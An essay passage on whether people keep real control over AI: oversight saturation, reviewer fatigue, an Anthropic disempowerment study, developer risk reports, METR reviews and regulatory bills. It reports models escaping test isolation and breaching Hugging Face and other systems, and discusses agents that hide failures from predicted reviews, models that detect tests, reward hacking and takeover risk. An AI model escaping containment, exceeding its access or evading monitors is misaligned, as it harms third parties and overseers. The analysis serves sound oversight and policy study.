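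### Checking 2,000 decisions a day

The simplest way for human control to become nominal is for AI agents to do more than people can oversee. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow. An organisation can be in this state for a long time before anything visibly fails.

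Suppose the agents in the benefits office make 2,000 decisions a day, and five reviewers check a random sample of 200, or 40 each. If 1% of all decisions are seriously wrong, the sample will contain about two of the 20 bad ones. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors they see will find an average of 1.6 a day. More careful reviewing would hardly help, because even perfect reviewers would find only about two. Checking every decision at the same pace would take 50 reviewers.

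Reviewers catch many more errors if they use the same 200 checks on the riskiest decisions. If a risk score places 15 of the 20 errors among the 200 riskiest decisions, the reviewers catch 12 of those 15.

| Use of the 200 daily checks | Serious errors made | Errors seen | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 2,000 decisions | 20 | 2 | 1.6 | 18.4 |
| Riskiest 200, containing 15 errors | 20 | 15 | 12 | 8 |
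| Riskiest 200, containing all 20 errors | 20 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Agents limited to 200 decisions | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends aiming human review at high-stakes or irreversible actions and at cases where an agent is unsure what people want. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) suggests that AI should handle low-risk tasks alone, propose decisions under supervision at moderate risk, and only assist a human decision-maker at high risk. The risk score should therefore reflect how bad and how permanent an error would be, as well as how likely it is, so that one wrongful eviction counts for more than ten late payments.

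Using a score to choose which decisions people review works only as well as the score itself. Reviewers will rarely see errors in decisions that look routine, and an agent that could predict which decisions people inspect could confine its failures to the rest. The office would be wise to have one reviewer check a random sample of decisions. That reviewer would find a serious error only about once every three days, but over a few months the results would show whether the error rate was rising.

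The last row of the table follows a proposal in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) to limit the flow of material to what reviewers can handle. This limit leaves by far the fewest errors, but 1,800 claims a day must wait or go to human caseworkers, which an office that bought the agents to save money will not want.

### Tired, trusting and out of practice

Reviewers may catch far fewer than the assumed 80% of the errors they see. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users by default to approve each command before it ran. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company later tested how well people spot dangerous commands. According to the website Hyrax, testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50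 or more requests.

At a 13.6% catch rate, the reviewers in the benefits office would find about 0.3 errors a day in a random sample and about two in the targeted one. These reviewers would therefore find slightly more errors in the targeted sample than excellent reviewers would find in the random one.

The test covered commands rather than benefit claims, and Anthropic used it to support a product decision. Its automated check caught 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 it made that check the default for most subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure proves little by itself, since most requests are probably safe. But Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that they read plans properly and click through the small steps. People may therefore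 give better answers when they are asked fewer, larger questions.

Reviewers who trust an AI can also do worse than they would alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. People tend to anchor on a suggestion they see before forming their own view.

Automation can also erode the skills people need to stay in control. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared in the rare emergencies when they have to take over. She called this an "irony of automation". Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same thing is happening with AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also worry about a feedback loop in which companies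 treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next system, and it learns from tired reviewers to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned not to believe everything a search engine found. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes a long series of actions for a person to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The reply is plausible, but some of their evidence is users' own reports, and no study has followed reviewers of AI agents over many years. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research uses artificial tasks or is theoretical, and that studies of real workplaces have only just begun.

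An employer can test its reviewers by planting known errors among the decisions and counting how many they catch. The benefits office could then replace the assumed 80% with a measured figure. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, regularly do the underlying work without AI, and gain nothing from approving the AI's view.

If nobody does the work unaided, the skill eventually disappears from the whole organisation. Richard Mitchell (2026), in *Beyond Symbolic Control*, argues that as AI displaces skilled workers, fewer people remain who can oversee it. He runs a company that develops explainable autonomous systems and offers no data, but the mechanism is straightforward. People who are good at checking claims learned by deciding them. If the office hires no caseworkers for ten years, it will have nobody to promote to reviewer and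 nobody to take over if it switches the agents off.

### Control over one's own decisions

People who ask a chatbot for personal advice have complete formal control, because they can always ignore the advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how much of that control is real. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from December 12 to 19, 2025. A tool summarised the conversations so that researchers did not need to read private chats.

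They define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade this person that the forest is degraded scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about nature, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position. The definition concerns people's grasp of their own situation, regardless of their wealth or freedom. It does not measure how much influence people in general have over society.

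A transcript seldom reveals someone's deeper values, so the study mostly measures a conversation's potential to lead to disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger Claude model rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Asking "should I send this now?" would be a mild case of handing over one's actions, while outsourcing many decisions across different parts of life would be a severe one. The stronger model also rated vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence and treating the AI as an authority, all of which were associated with higher rates of disempowerment.

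| What the study measured | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements, or actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% each |
| Severe user vulnerability | about 0.3% |
| Signs of beliefs actually distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs of actions actually distorted | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential, relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
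| Moderate or severe potential, society and culture | about 5% |
| Moderate or severe potential, health care and wellness | about 5% |
| Moderate or severe potential, software development | under 1% |

Software makes up about 40% of use, which keeps the overall rate low. Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them. In the most common pattern, users sought validation, the AI gave it, and the users built on it. Some people sent partners or relatives messages the AI had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

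Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down. Approval was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and for those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. It was well below average only where users had acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own, and many of these users had expressed regret. People apparently don't mind a distortion they haven't noticed, so their approval is poor evidence that they are still in control.

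This matters for training, because developers use models of human preferences to decide which answers to reward. The researchers tested one such model on 360 prompts they had designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. Training of this kind may not fix the problem, but the test gives little reason to think it makes the problem much worse.

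Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The researchers can't say why. More vulnerable people may have begun leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in the AI.

The figures are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a moderate case rated severe would count as agreement. The data come from one company's chatbot, whose models have since changed. The researchers saw single conversations but not what users did next, so they missed anyone who regretted following advice but never came back to say so. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether Claude does more harm than friends, who also flatter people and write their break-up messages.

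### Doctors, pilots and AI

Most delegation is different. People regularly hand decisions to doctors, pilots and accountants and get more of what they want as a result. An airline passenger has more control over whether she reaches Lisbon if she lets the pilot fly the plane. Delegation often increases control as Chin and colleagues define it, because it helps people achieve their goals. Sharma and colleagues also accept that deferring to someone need not disempower anybody. Losing a skill need not be disempowering either. For example, a sailor with GPS loses little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

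Some evidence suggests that people can delegate to AI in the same sensible way. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. They may have moved from checking every step to supervising, although they may also have been giving the agent harder tasks. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, an automated check did over six times better than people, so requiring a human to approve every action would have made those users less safe.

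The objection shows that real control doesn't require approving everything, but it doesn't show that handing decisions to AI is like going to the doctor. A doctor has great power over a patient's treatment and over what the patient believes about her health. Patients can accept this because doctors train for years, have to respect the patient's wishes and can lose their licence. Patients can also question someone and hold someone responsible if a treatment goes wrong.

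Kozlovski distinguishes answerability, being able to give the reasons for a decision, from accountability, being held responsible for it. When AI is involved, a person can be accountable without being answerable. He discusses Herbert, a personnel executive who turns down an applicant because an accredited hiring system, which is biased against Black women, recommended it. The company can call Herbert accountable because he made the decision, but if nobody can see how the software works, he can't give the real reason for it. Blaming him would also do little to help the next applicant.

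Patients can also take back control by refusing the next treatment or finding another doctor, just as Pettit's Andrea can get back the key to her alcohol cupboard with a day's notice. This is often harder with AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off-switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that act in unfamiliar situations or take irreversible actions. For example, switching off the benefits agents prevents further wrongful refusals but doesn't help a family that has already lost its home because of one.

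It also leaves the office with claims to decide. To be able to take that work back, the office would have to keep some people deciding claims by hand, and pay them every year even if the agents never failed. The longer the agents ran without trouble, the harder it would be to defend those salaries.

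## What developers plan for each stage

The leading developers organise their published plans for their most powerful systems around dangerous capabilities rather than what people will still be able to do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework names dangerous abilities, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems, and requires stronger safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also sets thresholds, including one for AI that automates AI research. Neither framework directly addresses whether people would stay in charge. To judge that, we have to ask what people would need to be able to do at each stage of AI's development, and whether the safeguards would let them do it.

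The stages overlap, but in order they are AI that assists people, supervised agents, AI that does most AI research, AI whose work nobody can check directly, and institutions that AI largely runs. In late 2026 the leading companies mostly use supervised agents and have started to hand over parts of their research to AI.

### AI that assists

A translator who uses AI to draft a contract must be able to notice a mistranslated clause and to finish the job if the service goes down. As long as she stays good at translating, she has most of what she needs for real control.

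In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into those for research, internal use and public release. The safeguards after release are meant to guard against misuse and against models that misbehave on a large scale. All of these safeguards act on the model, so whether a translator can still translate in five years depends on her and her employer.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes teams at the company that used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026 as AI agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. As OpenAI says, this removed a bottleneck. But the sessions probably also taught researchers how the company's systems worked, and OpenAI doesn't report how well those researchers would now manage without the agents.

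### Agents under supervision

Once AI systems act on their own, people need to see what the systems are doing, keep them within set boundaries and stop them in time. Stopping them matters more as they become more capable. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

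OpenAI plans to contain models while they are in development. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that OpenAI trains them without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

These rules followed a serious failure during OpenAI's internal tests of its models' hacking ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, and they were running with reduced safeguards so testers could see their full abilities.

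OpenAI then stopped some of its work, though some other research continued. On July 20 it shut down the service it used to run training environments, and restored it with more restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, on the latest models it planned to release. So a leading company can interrupt its own development, at least briefly, when something goes wrong.

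Limiting one model can make that model safer without slowing the company's research overall. After August 7, OpenAI allowed Astra to run only in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2%, but the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%. That increase made up for about 85% of the drop, so total use hardly changed.

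Anthropic had incidents of its own, and one took months to find. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to search roughly 141,000 test records, and that this search missed a set of records containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

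The company then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At one minute per flagged record, a person would have needed about 153,000 hours, or 77 years of full-time work, to do the review. Supervision on this scale already depends on AI, and in this case the model that did the checking belonged to the same family as the model under investigation.

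A 35-second stop helps only after somebody has noticed a problem, so it would have done nothing about an incident that went unnoticed for seven months.

### AI that does most AI research

If each new AI system can help build the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, people need to choose what the research is for, recognise when it is going wrong, and be able to slow it down. Slowing it down is harder than stopping a single agent because the whole company has come to depend on the pace of the research.

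OpenAI wants to reach this stage. It says it has already built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people at OpenAI set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company admits that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely with systems that act as people intend. It promises to slow or stop if it finds that it can't adequately safeguard a system.

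According to the September figures, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were already doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked by mid-August. But high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output, and over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents had finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in August. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a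 day.

An agent that fails at half its tasks is still very useful if a person can tell which ones it failed. The 46% figure is therefore evidence that the company can work faster, but not that it can do without its researchers. How long it will need them depends on the trend, and the evidence about that is mixed.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings from 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, when it reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent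 further acceleration over the next year.

Faster research affects how much a safety review can cover. If a company takes three months to review a model while its researchers work at twice the old pace, they will make what used to be six months of progress during the review. Across METR's range, they would make between 3.3 and 8.7 months of progress.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, goes further, saying that Anthropic seems to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

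Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the usual forecasts of AI progress are far too fast because they extrapolate from tests with clear right answers, while work inside a company is messier. One reconstruction from test scores implies that by September the best AI should have managed 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure for its real research tasks, which works out to about 12 minutes, and the gap is growing.

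Naam is persuasive about reliability, and anyone who expects OpenAI's researchers to be redundant next year has to explain the 12-minute figure. But he has little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. Research could also speed up considerably before agents become reliable, because people can discard failed attempts if the attempts take few resources and the failures are easy to see.

Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is a near enough danger to act on now. In the interview that Patel published in November 2026, he puts the risk of one within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and much higher if developers go ahead at full speed. He wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they are secure against theft, because otherwise someone could steal a dangerous system that a company had delayed and carry on with it. He also doubts that current risk assessments would reveal problems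 in time.

This makes the promise to stop when necessary look weaker than it sounds. OpenAI's two-week pause in July worked because the company could absorb the delay. Christiano worries about a pause of many months, with a far more valuable system and thieves who know it exists. One difficulty with his proposal is that a company could easily break the pause in private, because algorithms are ideas, which are much harder to monitor than data centres.

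### Work that people cannot check

Developers hope to use AI to make AI safe. OpenAI argues that an automated researcher can also do alignment research, so the systems that speed up AI development could also speed up work on alignment. Optimists add that checking a solution is often easier than finding it. For example, a mathematician may take years to find a proof that colleagues can verify in a week.

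That works well for proofs but less well for a claim such as "this training method produces honest models", since a model that detected it was being tested might behave honestly only during the test. Researchers could plant a known fault in a small model and see whether the method removed it, but success would not show that the method works on a much more capable one. People at this stage need some way to trust work they can't follow. They could use independent tests, have several AI systems that don't share the same faults check one another, or keep the AI's tasks small enough that its mistakes can be reversed.

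Christiano also hopes that AI systems will solve the problem, so he and the optimists disagree mostly about what should come first. Developers can currently fix cases of "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers wanted, and build better graders. He expects this to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, sums up Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press on as fast as they can.

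OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) recommends that nobody continue a leading-edge reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a complete argument backed by evidence, of the kind that aviation and nuclear power require. OpenAI calls such cases an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

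Anthropic has gone further in writing an argument down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which runs to over 70 pages on misalignment alone, rests on eight claims. These are some of them, in simplified form:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
- The harm to expect from known misalignment is low.
- Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
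- If it did exist, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

The last of these matters most at the present stage, because the worry is about a model with undetected bad aims. It is also where Anthropic is least confident. The company admits that its models may notice tests more often than it thinks, and that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

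In METR's October 2026 review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

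So the best outside support for the claim of low risk is that the models aren't yet capable enough to do the harm, and this reason will stop applying as they improve. A model's inability to do harm isn't evidence of how it will behave once it is able to. As models become more capable, the claim depends more on the remaining reasons, alignment and safeguards. A year earlier, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had judged the risk from the company's models to be "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

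The October review was light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though it removed nothing. A deeper investigation might have been more favourable or less. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks there is a more basic problem, which is that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system might undermine human control. A good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests, so auditors don't yet have a standard to check compliance against. Tests of ability have problems too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

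On present evidence, the developers have a research programme for this stage, and some of it is promising, but they have no demonstrated way for people to trust what they can't check.

### Institutions run largely by AI

A bank might use AI to approve loans, hire staff, negotiate with regulators and advise a board that accepts nearly all of its recommendations. People would need to be able to change the bank's purpose, replace whoever is responsible for it and run its essential parts without AI if necessary. Voters would need to be able to do the same with a government department through their representatives.

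Published plans offer very little here. OpenAI writes that AGI must be "democratically governed" and that any move to rapid self-improvement must depend on informed democratic choices. This is a principle, and it doesn't explain how voters would redirect a ministry staffed mostly by software, or who would understand the ministry well enough to tell them what had gone wrong.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, doubts that the usual safeguards could prevent job losses and concentrated power. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he points out that a safeguard stops a system from doing what it shouldn't, such as helping to build a bomb. But these harms come from customers using systems in permitted ways. For example, a filter wouldn't block a chief executive who replaces her managers with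 AI to keep up with competitors that have done so.

Aguirre expects people to lose control mainly through competition. A commander or an executive repeatedly gets good advice from an AI, and rivals who follow such advice act faster. At some point, he suggests, the person's job shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". He thinks people could eventually be unable to turn off the systems in charge, just as they can't now turn off the oil companies or the internet.

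This goes further than the evidence, since regulators sometimes forbid delegation and competition does not always reward it. A hospital whose AI makes a terrible mistake may lose patients to one that kept its doctors. Still, Aguirre is right that the developers' safeguards were designed for a different problem, and nothing in them would counter the pressure he describes.

AI companies may be the first institutions to test his prediction. In one extrapolation that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. If that happens, a company that promises to keep people in control of AI will depend on AI to understand its own work. High-level planning would be the task to watch, and agents did very little of it at OpenAI in August 2026.

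### Three answers about where to stop

The laboratories propose to continue with safeguards and to stop if the safeguards prove too weak. This plan responds to evidence and keeps the benefits of AI coming, which matters because people die when they are delayed. It depends on the company noticing the danger and being willing to act on it when a great deal of money is at stake. Some people in charge of the work want more than this. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules on the same weekend that OpenAI published its figures on how AI is accelerating its research.

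Mustafa Suleyman proposes building only AI that stays subordinate to people. His November 2025 essay on "humanist superintelligence" describes specialised systems that would always serve people and would not set their own goals. Because this limit is part of the design, control would not depend on someone noticing a problem and shutting the system down.

It is hard to tell from the essay exactly when a system would cross the line. A medical system that can read papers, write software and order experiments already has a fairly general range of skills. An agent could also combine ten specialised systems into something that behaves like a general one. The limits would bind only the companies that chose them. If a competitor sold a more autonomous product that customers preferred, Suleyman would have to persuade Microsoft to keep its limits despite losing sales.

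Aguirre wants governments to draw the line. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines AGI as the combination of three properties:

- high autonomy, or independence of action
- high generality, or a broad range of skills and the ability to adapt
- high intelligence, or competence at cognitive tasks

Full AGI matches or exceeds the most capable people in intelligence, generality and autonomy. Aguirre would allow systems that are strong in only one or two of these, which he calls Tool AI. A program that predicts protein shapes better than any biologist is intelligent but not general. A chatbot can be general without being very autonomous if it answers questions on everything but acts only when asked. He wants to prevent the combination of all three because it would allow a machine to replace a person completely.

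He proposes four measures. Developers would have to account for the computing power they use. Governments would set hard caps on the computing power used to train or run a model. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless, while builders of more limited tools would have a safe harbour. Regulation would become stricter as the risk rose, and developers of the most dangerous systems would have to guarantee safety and controllability before building them.

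Aguirre proposes caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. A model running constantly at the second cap would perform 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a few companies make the specialised chips, and those chips could have built-in security features.

The caps are the most precise of all these limits, but they limit only computing power. Suppose better algorithms doubled what a given amount of computing can achieve every year. After three years, a training run at the cap could achieve what would take eight times as much computing today, and could produce a system that Aguirre meant to forbid. Governments would have to keep lowering the caps or also restrict work on algorithms, which Christiano wants to pause. The liability rules don't have this weakness because they depend on what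 a system can do, but someone has to judge how autonomous or general the system is, and companies would dispute those judgments.

The agents of late 2026 have made the proposal much harder to carry out since Aguirre published it in March 2025. He could then describe most systems as lacking at least one of the three properties. An agent that can do a few days of research work under direction is fairly strong in all three, so governments would now have to take away agents that many companies use, as well as prevent new ones.

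Suleyman's medical superintelligence would probably count as Tool AI if it stayed within medicine and the caps, so he and Aguirre agree on much of what to build. They disagree about who should enforce the limit. Aguirre has the better argument, because a limit that applies to everyone removes the commercial disadvantage of following it. Aguirre also addresses the harm that delay could cause. He expects tools to deliver most of the medical and scientific benefits, and he would allow more autonomous systems later if humanity as a whole deliberately chose them after learning how to govern them. Nobody has measured how much slower cures would arrive without autonomous researchers.

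### What outsiders can require

Outsiders have more ways to judge AI developers than to overrule them. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives companies letter grades. For the December 2025 edition, the institute used public documents and a survey of the companies to gather evidence on 35 indicators in six areas. Eight independent experts used this evidence to grade eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got above a D in the area that covers plans for controlling AI smarter than people.

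The grades are expert opinions, and companies score better for publishing more. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, though it left the grading to its panel. OpenAI and Anthropic published much fuller documents in 2026, after that edition came out, so the D may be out of date as a judgement of how much the companies disclose. METR's October review suggests it is less out of date as a judgement of whether the plans would work.

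METR can work inside AI companies only because they allow it. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff began to receive nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk team in October, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. But Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information from METR's November assessment, and it used that right heavily.

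Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR is too small, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Gyges is right about METR's lack of power but undervalues the information it provides. Without METR, the public would not know that Anthropic might have passed its own warning threshold. Reviews can also change what a company writes. After reviewing Anthropic's February report on automated research, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version.

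Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to look after the company's public mission, can also ask for an outside review of the risk report. The Trust had not done so when the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* appeared.

Governments can require more, but so far they have mostly asked companies to act voluntarily. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Donald Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Cotra's point about missing standards applies here too, because minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors a month before it is settled what the auditors should check.

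The US government can take a company's models off the market, as it did with Anthropic's in June. Congress can also demand documents. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence missing from METR's public report, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

Three proposals before Congress would go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in October would have overridden many of them, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

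| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions; power to limit how fast capabilities grow |

The MONITOR Act requires approval before release, so it would not stop a model from causing harm while its developer is still training or testing it, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Government evaluators inside the company might have a better chance of catching that, and unlike METR, they would not need the company's permission to stay. Of the three, the SAFE AI Act is also the only one that could directly limit the pace of automated research. But most of its measures would not start until 18 months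 after it became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for its automated researcher.

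## Whether human labour keeps its economic value

The bills before Congress are about dangerous models, but a safe model can still do someone's job for less money. The effect on that person's pay depends on which other tasks machines can do, how much compute those tasks require, and how much compute is available.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation often use Daron Acemoğlu and Pascual Restrepo's model, which treats a job as a bundle of tasks. An accountant, for example, enters invoices, chases late payers and advises clients. When software takes over the invoices, it reduces the demand for her work. But it also makes the firm's service cheaper, so clients buy more of it and need more of her advice. Eventually the software may also create new tasks, such as checking its entries for fraud.

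A short formula shows how these effects combine:

*w* = *s* × *Y* / *L*

Here *w* is the average wage, *s* is the labour share, *Y* is total output and *L* is the number of workers. Displacement lowers *s*, higher productivity raises *Y*, and new tasks raise *s* again if people do them. Suppose automation raises output by 10% but lowers the labour share from 60% to 50%. Wages fall by about 8%, and output would have to rise by 20% to keep them level. If new tasks brought the labour share back up to 56%, the same 10% rise in output would leave wages almost 3% higher.

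Automation can make an economy richer while making its workers poorer. This is most likely when the machine is only slightly better than the person it replaces. A self-service checkout, for example, can displace a cashier without making groceries much cheaper.

New tasks would do nothing for the labour share if AI learned them as fast as they appeared, as Amodei fears.

### As machines take over more tasks

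*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines can do a steadily growing range of them. In its model, automation first raises wages because the economy becomes more productive, and later lowers them because too few tasks are left for people.

A simplified model of the same kind shows why. Suppose that output requires many equally important tasks, that one machine can do as much as one person, and that machines do a share Φ of the tasks. The wage is then

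*w* = ((1 − Φ) × *Y* / *L*)^(1/σ)

where σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. A value below 1 means that it can't do so easily. If σ is ½ and there are *K* machines, output is

*Y* = 1 / (Φ² / *K* + (1 − Φ)² / *L*)

Both formulas hold until the wage falls to what a machine earns. After that, a person and a machine are interchangeable, and each earns 1 in this table's units.

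| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage, 4 machines per worker | Labour share | Wage, 16 machines per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.56 | 80% | 3.54 | 94% |
| 80% | 1.00 | 20% | 6.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.00 | 20% | 2.72 | 16% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 20% | 1.00 | 6% |

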